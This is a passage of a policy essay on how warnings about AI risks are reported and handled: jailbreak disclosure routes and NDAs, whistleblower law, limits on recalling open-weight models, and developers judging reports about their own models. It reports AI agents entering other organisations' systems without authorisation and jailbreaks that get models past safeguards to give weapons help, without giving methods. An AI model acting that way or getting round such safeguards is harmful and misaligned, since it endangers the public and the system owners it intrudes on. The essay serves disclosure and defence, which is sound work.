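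Victims can also supply evidence that the developer lacks. Services Australia went through its own logs to check whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described. Such checks get harder over time because organisations delete old logs.

A sensible rule would therefore require two notices. The developer would send the first within about 48 hours of having good reason to think that its agent had entered or altered someone else's system, and would identify anything still uncertain. It would send the second when it had finished investigating. The deadline could be longer if the agent had merely submitted a junk form, though the police would want to know at once if that form was a false tip in a murder inquiry.

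The first notice should go to a person who can act on it, with a copy to the national cybersecurity agency, and the sender should telephone if nobody acknowledges it. Developers should not assume the victim has read an email, because their agent caused the problem and they may be the only ones who know about it. OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, so if its agents entered anyone's systems before then, the owners will probably have to find out for themselves.

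## Findings made by independent researchers and employees

Services Australia did not know that an agent had entered its portal. By contrast, someone who finds a jailbreak usually knows which model it affects, but may struggle to get anyone at the company to read the report and may face legal trouble for trying.

An independent researcher may find a universal jailbreak that gets several companies' models to give detailed help with a chemical weapon, and want it fixed before a terrorist finds it too, but have no contract with any of the companies. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a similar case. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed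 xAI about a universal jailbreak. He enclosed partly redacted screenshots that included step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

xAI may have acted on the report without telling him. But a researcher who hears nothing can't know whether to wait, try someone else or warn the public. Gleave's personal contacts got FAR.AI further, since developers did listen to it. Even so, they disputed how serious its findings were, set their own timetables for fixes and gave no guarantee of acting.

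### What each developer accepts

Anthropic has the most reporting routes, and a researcher would have to work out which one fits. Its paid scheme, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone can use the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), which mentions neither requirement. Like the paid scheme, it covers only biological threats. A separate programme, launched after the Fable 5 shutdown, accepts reports of jailbreaks that get that model to help with hacking.

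A chemical weapon fits none of these, so the student would have to send an email. It is unclear which address to use, because the terms of Anthropic's security bounty, dated May 2026, give one address for jailbreaks and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives another.

OpenAI pays more but offers fewer routes. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its occasional biology contests into a standing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. In March, OpenAI (2026) also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as an attacker hijacking someone else's agent. Jailbreaks are outside its scope, though OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. The student could try to argue that hers qualifies.

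Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bounty, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It wants researchers to report them through the feedback buttons in its products instead, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they had nowhere to describe the method that produced it and received no acknowledgement. Another form, for unlawful content, came with a warning that submitting it did not guarantee action.

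Meta's bug bounty programme pays researchers who report privacy and security flaws in its language models, such as ways of extracting training data. As of April 2026, its terms don't mention jailbreaks, but Meta treats reports outside the programme's scope as invalid and promises a response only to valid ones. It also asks researchers not to contact staff in other ways about a report. Meta uses large rewards to attract outside testers in other areas, offering up to $300,000 for flaws in the secure computing environment behind a WhatsApp feature.

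xAI directs jailbreak reports to the address that Barton-Cooper used, while its paid programme covers security flaws. xAI's *Trust & Safety* promises that the company takes every report seriously, but sets no deadline for a reply.

| Route for a jailbreak | Scope | NDA | Telling others | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: paid bounty | Biological threats | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent | No deadline |
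| Anthropic: public form | Biological threats | None mentioned | No stated limit | No deadline |
| Anthropic: hacking programme | Fable 5 | No | Other affected developers freely; the public once timing is agreed | No stated deadline |
| OpenAI: private bounty | Biological threats | Yes | NDA covers findings | No deadline |
| Google: product feedback | Any unsafe answer | No | No stated limit | No acknowledgement |
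| Meta | No dedicated route | Not applicable | Not applicable | Valid security reports only |
| xAI: email | Any jailbreak | None mentioned | No stated limit | No deadline |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That is too strong, because Anthropic has a public form that accepts biological jailbreaks and email addresses that accept jailbreaks of any kind. The claim is fairer if "safe" means that the researcher can expect a reply and protection from legal action.

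The student could also approach 0DIN, a bounty programme that pays for jailbreaks of other companies' models. As of June 2026, it covered models from Google, Meta and Microsoft, among others. Payment from 0DIN wouldn't oblige Google to fix anything.

### Silence as a condition of reporting

Members of Anthropic's paid bounty programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The terms OpenAI set in April for its biology bounty put all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

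In return for giving up the right to speak, researchers can make authorised attacks on a free version of Anthropic's latest model without breaking the company's ordinary usage rules. Some secrecy is also sensible because they see the harmful biology questions that Anthropic uses for testing.

A ban on telling other developers is harder to justify. If the student's jailbreak also worked on Gemini, she would need to tell Google, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the NDAs leave it unclear whether she could. Anthropic's general disclosure policy asks researchers to report a flaw separately to each affected company and promises never to restrict such reports. But a signed NDA would probably override a general statement on a website, so a careful participant would have to ask for Anthropic's consent first.

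Neither company's published terms make an exception for telling a government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want one, along with permission to report to other developers and to describe findings in general terms after a fix or a set delay. They suspect that the current terms protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. A jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on other models, which is a better argument for secrecy than they allow. But it only justifies withholding the method from the public, and it is also the best reason to tell other developers.

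Anthropic's hacking programme already meets several of these demands. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to pressure on Anthropic after the government forced Fable 5 offline. The timing supports their explanation, but security researchers are also used to publishing their work and might have ignored a programme that forbade it.

### Legal risk and safe harbours

The student may have broken the rules before she reports anything, because developers' usage policies usually forbid asking for weapons instructions. Longpre and Appel, summarising a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, add that terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection. Testing whether a jailbreak works reliably can require hundreds of automated prompts, which a developer that reads its terms broadly could treat as a breach of contract.

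The paper proposes a safe harbour, under which a developer would publish rules of engagement for testers and commit not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that they had broken those rules. The rules would cover safety problems as well as conventional security flaws.

Anthropic's safe harbour gives the researcher less protection. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it alone decides who has done so. The researcher must not live in a country under US sanctions. More importantly, the policy covers technical flaws in Anthropic's computer systems and excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic therefore invites the researcher to email her jailbreak without clearly promising not to sue her for finding it. A lawsuit against someone who accepted that invitation seems unlikely, but she has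 to decide whether to start testing without being sure.

For an independent researcher, losing her account is probably a greater risk than a lawsuit. A system that monitors traffic for weapons requests can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal, and a ban could end her project before she has enough evidence for a report. A promise not to sue doesn't prevent this. In 2024, Longpre and another group of researchers asked developers for a second promise, not to suspend the accounts of people doing good-faith safety research. Developers could keep this promise and still guard against abuse if they registered researchers in advance, as the bounties already do. Registration would exclude people who find a jailbreak by accident, so they would need a way to appeal against a ban.

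### A common report form, and what developers have adopted

Longpre and his co-authors also drafted a standard report. It identifies the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies it violates and adds tags to help the recipient set priorities. For harmful answers, they recommend stating how often the prompts produce them.

Reporting how often an attempt succeeds would help with a problem Google described in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A model may respond differently to the same input, so when staff fail to reproduce a report, they can't tell whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake, or the behaviour happens only once in a hundred attempts. A researcher who reports 30 successes in 100 attempts tells them roughly how many times to try.

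Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty for a different reason. It says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. OpenAI once took a similar view. The 2024 terms for the security bounty it ran on Bugcrowd described model safety issues as a poor fit because they were not separate bugs that it could fix directly, and sent researchers to another form. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic had a classifier for Amazon's technique ready in less than three weeks, which also suggests that a developer can respond to a particular report even if it will never eliminate jailbreaks. The difficulty of fixing a problem is a poor reason not to acknowledge the report.

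Developers have adopted some of the 2025 proposals. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* listed only one programme for OpenAI, a one-off offer of early access for safety testers with no payments announced. OpenAI now has a standing paid programme, and Anthropic has added its hacking programme. Researchers have also built FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to an established software-security body, though developers don't have to respond to it.

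Protections for researchers have changed much less. Anthropic wrote its May 2026 bounty terms for security flaws, and they still exclude jailbreaks. Its promise to acknowledge a submission within three business days is part of those terms. Developers have been more willing to pay selected researchers than to make commitments to the rest.

### Employees, contractors and evaluators' staff

An employee can know about dangers that no outsider could find. The first signs of trouble with OpenAI's agents, for example, were visible only inside the company. An employee who reports such a danger risks her salary and career, and confidentiality clauses may cover everything she knows.

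California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a danger, or to use a contract to prevent such a report. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

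Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. No developer has made a comparable promise to outsiders who report jailbreaks.

SB 53's definition of a covered employee excludes many people who might notice a problem first. An engineer who maintains servers and finds hundreds of agents exchanging messages on an unauthorised board probably isn't responsible for assessing catastrophic risk, so the act may not protect her. Even a safety researcher would have to connect the messages to a possible catastrophe large enough to meet the act's threshold. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but it mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and an alarming test result may not involve any.

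SB 53's whistleblower clause protects employees of frontier developers, so it does not cover genuine independent contractors or an evaluator's staff. It would not cover someone at Irregular who thought a customer was concealing a break-in, because Irregular is not a frontier developer. It also would not cover METR's staff, even if they worked inside a developer's offices, so the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would need protection in their contracts.

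EU law covers more people. Since August 2026, the AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, former staff and people who work for a company's suppliers. An evaluator's employee testing a model for a developer would probably qualify, and an NDA could not remove the protection. The independent student would not qualify, because she has no working relationship with the developer.

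The directive also protects a worker who goes public if she reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, normally within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. But her report must concern an actual or suspected breach of EU law, and a jailbreak by itself is not one. The directive takes effect through national laws, so it may also be little help to someone employed in San Francisco, where many of these companies' staff work.

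The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would fill several of the gaps in American law. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without showing that a catastrophe was possible. Employers couldn't make workers sign these rights away. The bill would protect a consultant whom a developer hired directly, but it is less clear whether it would protect someone employed by an outside evaluator. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

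### Publishing when nobody answers

A student who has emailed every developer about a jailbreak and heard nothing may consider publishing it. Coordinated disclosure in software security offers a precedent. Researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months, during which they could privately tell other affected companies. The prospect of publication gave the software's maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

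Developers may need a reason to respond to a jailbreak report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a company may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help people sue it for negligence. Such a company might also prefer not to acknowledge a jailbreak report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no evidence that this explains xAI's silence, and an overworked safety team would explain it just as well. A public deadline would put pressure on the company to respond in either case.

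Publication also informs people whom the developer might never tell. Other companies could check their own models, governments could ask questions, and businesses could reconsider what they had built. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what was wrong with it. Some jailbreakers already post their findings on X instead of seeking bounties.

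The argument against publishing is much stronger for a jailbreak than for an ordinary software flaw. When a researcher publishes a flaw in a program, its users can often protect themselves by switching off a feature or disconnecting a server. People endangered by a chemical weapon built with a jailbroken model's help can't protect themselves this way, because the developer controls the model. An attacker may be able to use a published jailbreak within minutes. Publishing it to pressure one company could also expose the models of other companies that haven't been warned.

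Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks that reflects this danger. One of its four measures is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the top score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. Publishing a finding would therefore raise its severity.

If a jailbreak would help someone kill large numbers of people, the student should not publish it while it still works on any widely used model, however badly the developers have treated her. Some criminals may find it anyway, but she doesn't know how many already have, and she can't undo publication. For milder jailbreaks, it seems reasonable to set a fixed deadline and then publish, as researchers do with software flaws.

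She can still publish that the jailbreak exists, which models it affects, when she reported it and who replied. Barton-Cooper did much the same ten months after his report to xAI, when he described the report without explaining the method. This puts less pressure on a company than a working demonstration would, because the company can dismiss a claim that nobody else has checked. Before publishing, the student could ask a government testing institute, or the safety team of another affected developer, to confirm privately that the jailbreak works. If she has already signed an NDA, she may need the silent developer's permission to ask them.

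## Warnings about open-weight models that cannot be recalled

Keeping a dangerous jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it makes sense only if the fix reaches everyone. A fix to a closed model does, because every request goes to a copy that the developer or a cloud host runs. Users of an open-weight model can run their own copies, so a fix reaches only those who install it.

### Why a developer can't take back its weights

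In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If someone had found an equally bad fault in it, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it could not have deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

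Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep it on a private server and pass it on without the developer knowing. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's download records, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025.

People also adapt open models and upload the results under new names. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fault in a popular model can therefore spread to many products at once. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

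Safeguards don't reliably keep working once a model's weights are released. The filters that check requests to a closed model are separate programs, and someone with their own copy of a model doesn't have to run them. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo this training. Casper and colleagues think developers can at best make it laborious to undo. Even then, one skilled team can do the work and publish the modified model for everyone else.

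The largest models need expensive hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk from frontier open-weight models. But smaller models can also do damage. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

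### What happened when companies removed models

Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it within hours because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, so even this quick deletion did not take it out of circulation.

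Announcing a removal in advance can make things worse. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, said it would ban models designed to imitate real people, some of which had been used to make pornography without consent. It gave uploaders a short time before the models disappeared. Other users organised an effort to save them, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. After Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* identified particular models to Hugging Face, the company removed some of them but not all.

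Hugging Face has been similarly selective about hacking models. Its rules forbid models meant for breaking into systems or producing malicious code. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on Transformer. The same uploader's other unrestricted models stayed up, including a GLM-5.3 version that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels suggesting that someone had removed their safeguards.

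Repositories can check for ordinary malware more easily than for dangerous capabilities, because a scanner can look for a hidden program in a file, but someone has to run a model and test its answers to find out whether it can help build a weapon. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that in November a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five that hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. Hugging Face disabled them after 2,428 downloads, but one copy remained on Ollama, another distribution service.

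Removing an open-weight model from hosting platforms is still worthwhile because fewer casual users will find it, but removal does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

### What a warning can still achieve

Tse and colleagues say that if a developer learns, after releasing an open-weight model, that it is unacceptably dangerous, only responses across the wider ecosystem remain.

| Response | Who can do it | What it achieves |
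|---|---|---|
| Remove the model from repositories | The repository, or the developer for its own page | Fewer casual downloads; existing copies survive |
| Stop running the model for customers | Cloud hosts and the developer's own service | Cuts off people who lack the hardware to run it |
| Withdraw the licence | The developer, if the licence allows it | Deters law-abiding businesses |
| Publish an advisory | The developer, the repository, the finder or a government agency | Lets deployers protect their products, but may inform criminals |
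| Fix the next version | The developer | Protects people who upgrade |
| Warn likely targets privately | The developer, the finder or a government agency | Gives particular organisations time to prepare |
| Harden defences | Software makers, infrastructure operators and suppliers of synthetic DNA | Works against every model with the same ability |

Withdrawing the licence is the least effective response. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants permission irrevocably. Other licences forbid harmful uses, but criminals would ignore these restrictions, and Tse and colleagues note that the restrictions often disappear when someone uploads an altered version of the model.

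Whether to publish an advisory depends on who the fault endangers. If a model has a hidden backdoor that makes it misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, the likely victims are the businesses using it, and an advisory lets them replace or repair their copies. If the model is unexpectedly good at attacking hospital networks, criminals can learn from an advisory which model to download. Private warnings to hospitals and their software suppliers would be safer, although they may leak when hundreds of organisations receive them.

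Strengthening defences is the only response that can stop a determined attacker who already has a copy of the model. When a software maker fixes a security hole, no attacker can use it, with or without a model. Checks by DNA suppliers make it harder to obtain a dangerous sequence, whichever model helped the buyer design it. These measures take time, and defenders may not have enough of it.

### How much time defenders have

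A warning about a dangerous ability in a closed model gives people time to prepare if open-weight models can't yet match it. AISI calls the time until they catch up "preparation time". *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, puts this gap at 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

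Other estimates use different tests. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI compared models on hacking, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research institute Epoch AI to find when closed models had reached the level of the best open one. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does the same with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

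| Source | Open-weight model | Skills compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | Five fields, including hacking | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, by November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
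| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General index | 177 days |

The two results for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by three months because the testers measured different things. The model did worse on AISI's long simulated attacks than on the short tasks, and worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. The Decoder suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and that independent measurements show a steadier gap between American and Chinese models than CAISI's do.

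Open-weight models seem closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came before K3.1 Pro, it was well behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks, according to The Decoder. But its safeguards did not stop it from helping with the attacks it was capable of.

According to Raschka's figures, a model called Ergo matched the general score of Claude Fable 5. Amazon published Ergo's weights for anyone to download on 1 December, 175 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and less than six months after a warning from Amazon led to Fable 5's withdrawal. The matching score does not show that Ergo is as good at hacking as Fable 5.

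The gap may also widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* puts it at up to nine months for Chinese models and gives two reasons: the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American developers are making their models harder to copy. AISI doesn't claim to know whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

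Current evidence suggests that defenders should plan on having roughly three to eight months to prepare after a closed model's public release. If an evaluator finds the ability before release and its contract lets it tell defenders, they also gain the time remaining until launch. That may be long enough to fix a widely used program, but hardly long enough for a hospital to replace old equipment. If the ability is first found in an open-weight model, defenders get no such time, because anyone can already use the model.

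### How the law treats open weights

The EU AI Act excuses developers of open-source general-purpose models from some of its paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. Tse and colleagues list evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reporting and protection against cyberattacks among the duties that remain.

These duties fit open-weight models poorly after release. The Code of Practice counts its reporting deadlines from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, and a developer without logs may never learn this. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer of an open-weight model could delete its own page and stop selling access, but it couldn't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

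Someone who removes an open model's safeguards will almost never use enough computing power to become the modified model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. The original developer's duties apply to the model it published, so usually nobody has duties for the more dangerous version.

California's SB 53 makes no exception for open weights, and its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy and modify it. A company that publishes the weights of a large enough model therefore has to report critical safety incidents. A person who makes small changes to someone else's model would probably fall outside both this law and New York's RAISE Act.

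California lists four reportable events. One is injury or death after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or alters them, which makes little sense for a model that everyone may download and change. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act doesn't let New York effectively monitor risks from open models, and that a threshold based on computing power misses the danger from more efficient models and from agents. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which would bring in deployers and hosts, who can see incidents that the developer of an open model can't.

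### When the developer is abroad, silent or gone

Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, China's main rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, whether the model is open or closed. They therefore have little effect on a copy running on an American server. Beijing is reportedly considering limits on overseas access to China's most capable systems, but these would not affect weights already downloaded. The EU requires a foreign developer of a model with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU, so regulators there should at least have someone to contact.

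A foreign developer may not answer a warning. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, told Moonshot AI about a jailbreak of Kimi 2.6 and heard nothing back, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. CBS got no reply either. Even if Moonshot had responded quickly, it would have helped only people who use its own service or install later versions.

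If the developer of an open-weight model has gone out of business, nobody is left to publish a corrected version under its name. Anyone with the skill can still study and repair the weights, which would be impossible with a closed model whose owner had disappeared. The developer's absence matters more for trust than for repair, since users would have to decide which stranger's corrected version to install.

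Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes. For ordinary use, it seems reasonable to make whoever controls a copy that other people rely on responsible for acting on warnings about it. A repository would be responsible for its page, a cloud host for its service, and a company such as Cursor for the coding model that, according to The Decoder, it built on a Chinese open-weight model. Cursor can change its copy of the model, whereas a deployer of a closed model has to ask the developer to make changes.

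Developers, cloud hosts and deployers can do little about a criminal who has a private copy of an open-weight model. A government testing institute is better placed to take responsibility for that part of the warning, because it can test an open model without the developer's permission and pass its findings to the bodies that protect hospitals and power grids. AISI already does the testing, but it has no obligation to follow up each finding until the people at risk have acted.

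### Testing before release

Developers can't recall open weights, so many researchers conclude that warnings have to come before the weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models have "no undo button" and recommends treating the most advanced ones separately, because the ten most downloaded models differ so much in ability.

Testing an open model has to cover what others could turn it into. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it, and to set stricter limits than for a closed model. OpenAI did some of this before it released gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open models from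 DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

That comparison can support releasing the model, because criminals could already download others like it. Researchers call the danger a release adds to what is already available its marginal risk. This is a sensible measure for a single release, but it works poorly for a series because each developer can justify its model by pointing to the previous one. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable.

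A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. This appears to be one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never learned. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power of the subsequent training, though it discarded many harmless documents. Filtering has worked better for broad scientific fields such as biology than for narrow topics, and an attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It may work badly for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge. A user can also supply the missing information in a prompt.

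Releasing a model in stages gives testers more time. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, say that the company first let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI did this because it knew the model could be used for harm. By early October, Hugging Face was removing a version meant for attackers. 何 reports that Anthropic, a competitor, got the model to write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that with its safeguards removed the model complied with every harmful request in the tests. Z.AI's partners may have used the extra weeks to fix their software, but the staged release did not keep the model from people who wanted to misuse it.

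Tests can also miss a model's risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists estimating a model's worst behaviour after realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. Some models can tell a test from real use, and methods for evaluating safeguards can overstate how durable they are. A developer that finds a testing error after release can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall open weights, so it has to get the results right before it publishes them.

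### The case for wide access

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that the risks were "real and distinct", but argued that open models let more people find and repair vulnerabilities, and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. Both sides have commercial interests, since NVIDIA sells chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

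Hugging Face provides the best evidence for the companies. When its staff tried to analyse the July break-in with leading closed models, the safeguards blocked them because the models' providers could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*, the staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Developers could partly solve this by loosening restrictions for verified defenders, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

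Open weights also benefit independent researchers. Some safety research requires direct access to a model's weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making such work possible on a model near the frontier. A researcher who downloads a model can test it without risking her account with the developer, and can examine a flaw closely without waiting for the developer to reply.

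The comparison between open-weight models and open-source software is weaker for fixing faults than for finding them. When volunteers repair a program, the people at risk are usually those who run it, so they have good reason to install the repair. The same is true of an open model that gives bad medical advice. But if a model helps someone make chemical weapons, the people at risk don't control that person's copy, and that person doesn't want to replace it with a safer one.

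The argument for openness is therefore strong for faults that harm a model's users and weak for abilities that help its users harm others. For a model near the frontier, a developer could get much of the benefit of openness by letting outside researchers study the weights under supervision for several months before publishing them. If the researchers found an ability that would help users harm others, the developer could still decide not to publish.

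## The developer as judge of warnings about its own model

A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model after release can do almost everything needed to address it if the model is closed, but little if the weights are open. However, the developer of a closed model also decides how serious each warning is, and it bears most of the burden of taking one seriously.

### Four jobs in one company

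When a researcher emails a hacking jailbreak to the company that built the model, the company does four jobs. As recipient, it acknowledges the email and passes it to staff who understand it. As judge, it tries to reproduce the jailbreak and decides how dangerous it is. As fixer, it retrains a classifier, changes the model or takes it offline. As publisher, it decides whether and when to tell customers, other developers, the authorities and the public.

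Of these jobs, only fixing a closed model has to belong to the developer, because it takes the weights and training systems, which the developer keeps to itself. Anyone with a staffed inbox and the researcher's trust can receive a report. A judge needs access to the model, experts in the subject and other models for comparison. A publisher needs the facts and the freedom to disclose them. The jobs went to different parties by accident in June 2026, when Amazon took its Fable 5 jailbreak to the White House, officials judged it, and Anthropic had to fix it.

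### The case for the developer

The best reason to leave a warning with the developer is that the developer can follow the problem from beginning to end. It can run the same prompts with the safeguards on and off to help locate the fault, and search its logs to find out whether criminals used those prompts first. An outside judge can work out what a jailbreak makes possible but not what people have already done with it. Keeping everything in one company also means that fewer people know the method, and that the company can't blame a slow fix on someone else's bad rating.

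The developer also knows what it meant to block. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes a researcher who claimed, within days of the launch, to have broken the model's safety controls by manipulating prompts. Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass its classifiers. Anthropic may well have been right, because getting a model to do something its developer permits is not a jailbreak. But outsiders had trouble checking, since Anthropic had not yet published its detailed list of what the classifiers should stop.

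When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic listed ransomware and other malware as prohibited. It also blocks exploit development and penetration testing until it has better ways of recognising legitimate users. Debugging and log analysis are meant to be allowed, though the classifiers sometimes block them by mistake. A researcher whose report Anthropic rejects can at least compare the rejection with this list, and any developer could easily publish a similar one.

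Still, being able to repair a fault doesn't make a company impartial about how bad it is, and outsiders can judge some things better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave runs, tested all four in the same way. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but getting past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. If Anthropic had published the same ranking of its competitors, few people would have trusted it.

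The developer's logs are also incomplete. If criminals use a jailbreak through Bedrock, the evidence is with AWS, assuming AWS kept it.

### The conflict of interest

The argument against letting a developer judge warnings about its own model has three premises: the developer gains from a low rating, it controls both the rating and the timing, and nobody can overrule it. If all three hold, ratings will tend to be too low, and outsiders won't know which ones to doubt.

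A developer has fairly clear reasons to give a warning a low rating, since a high one commits it to urgent work, stricter filters that annoy paying customers, and perhaps withdrawing the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing.

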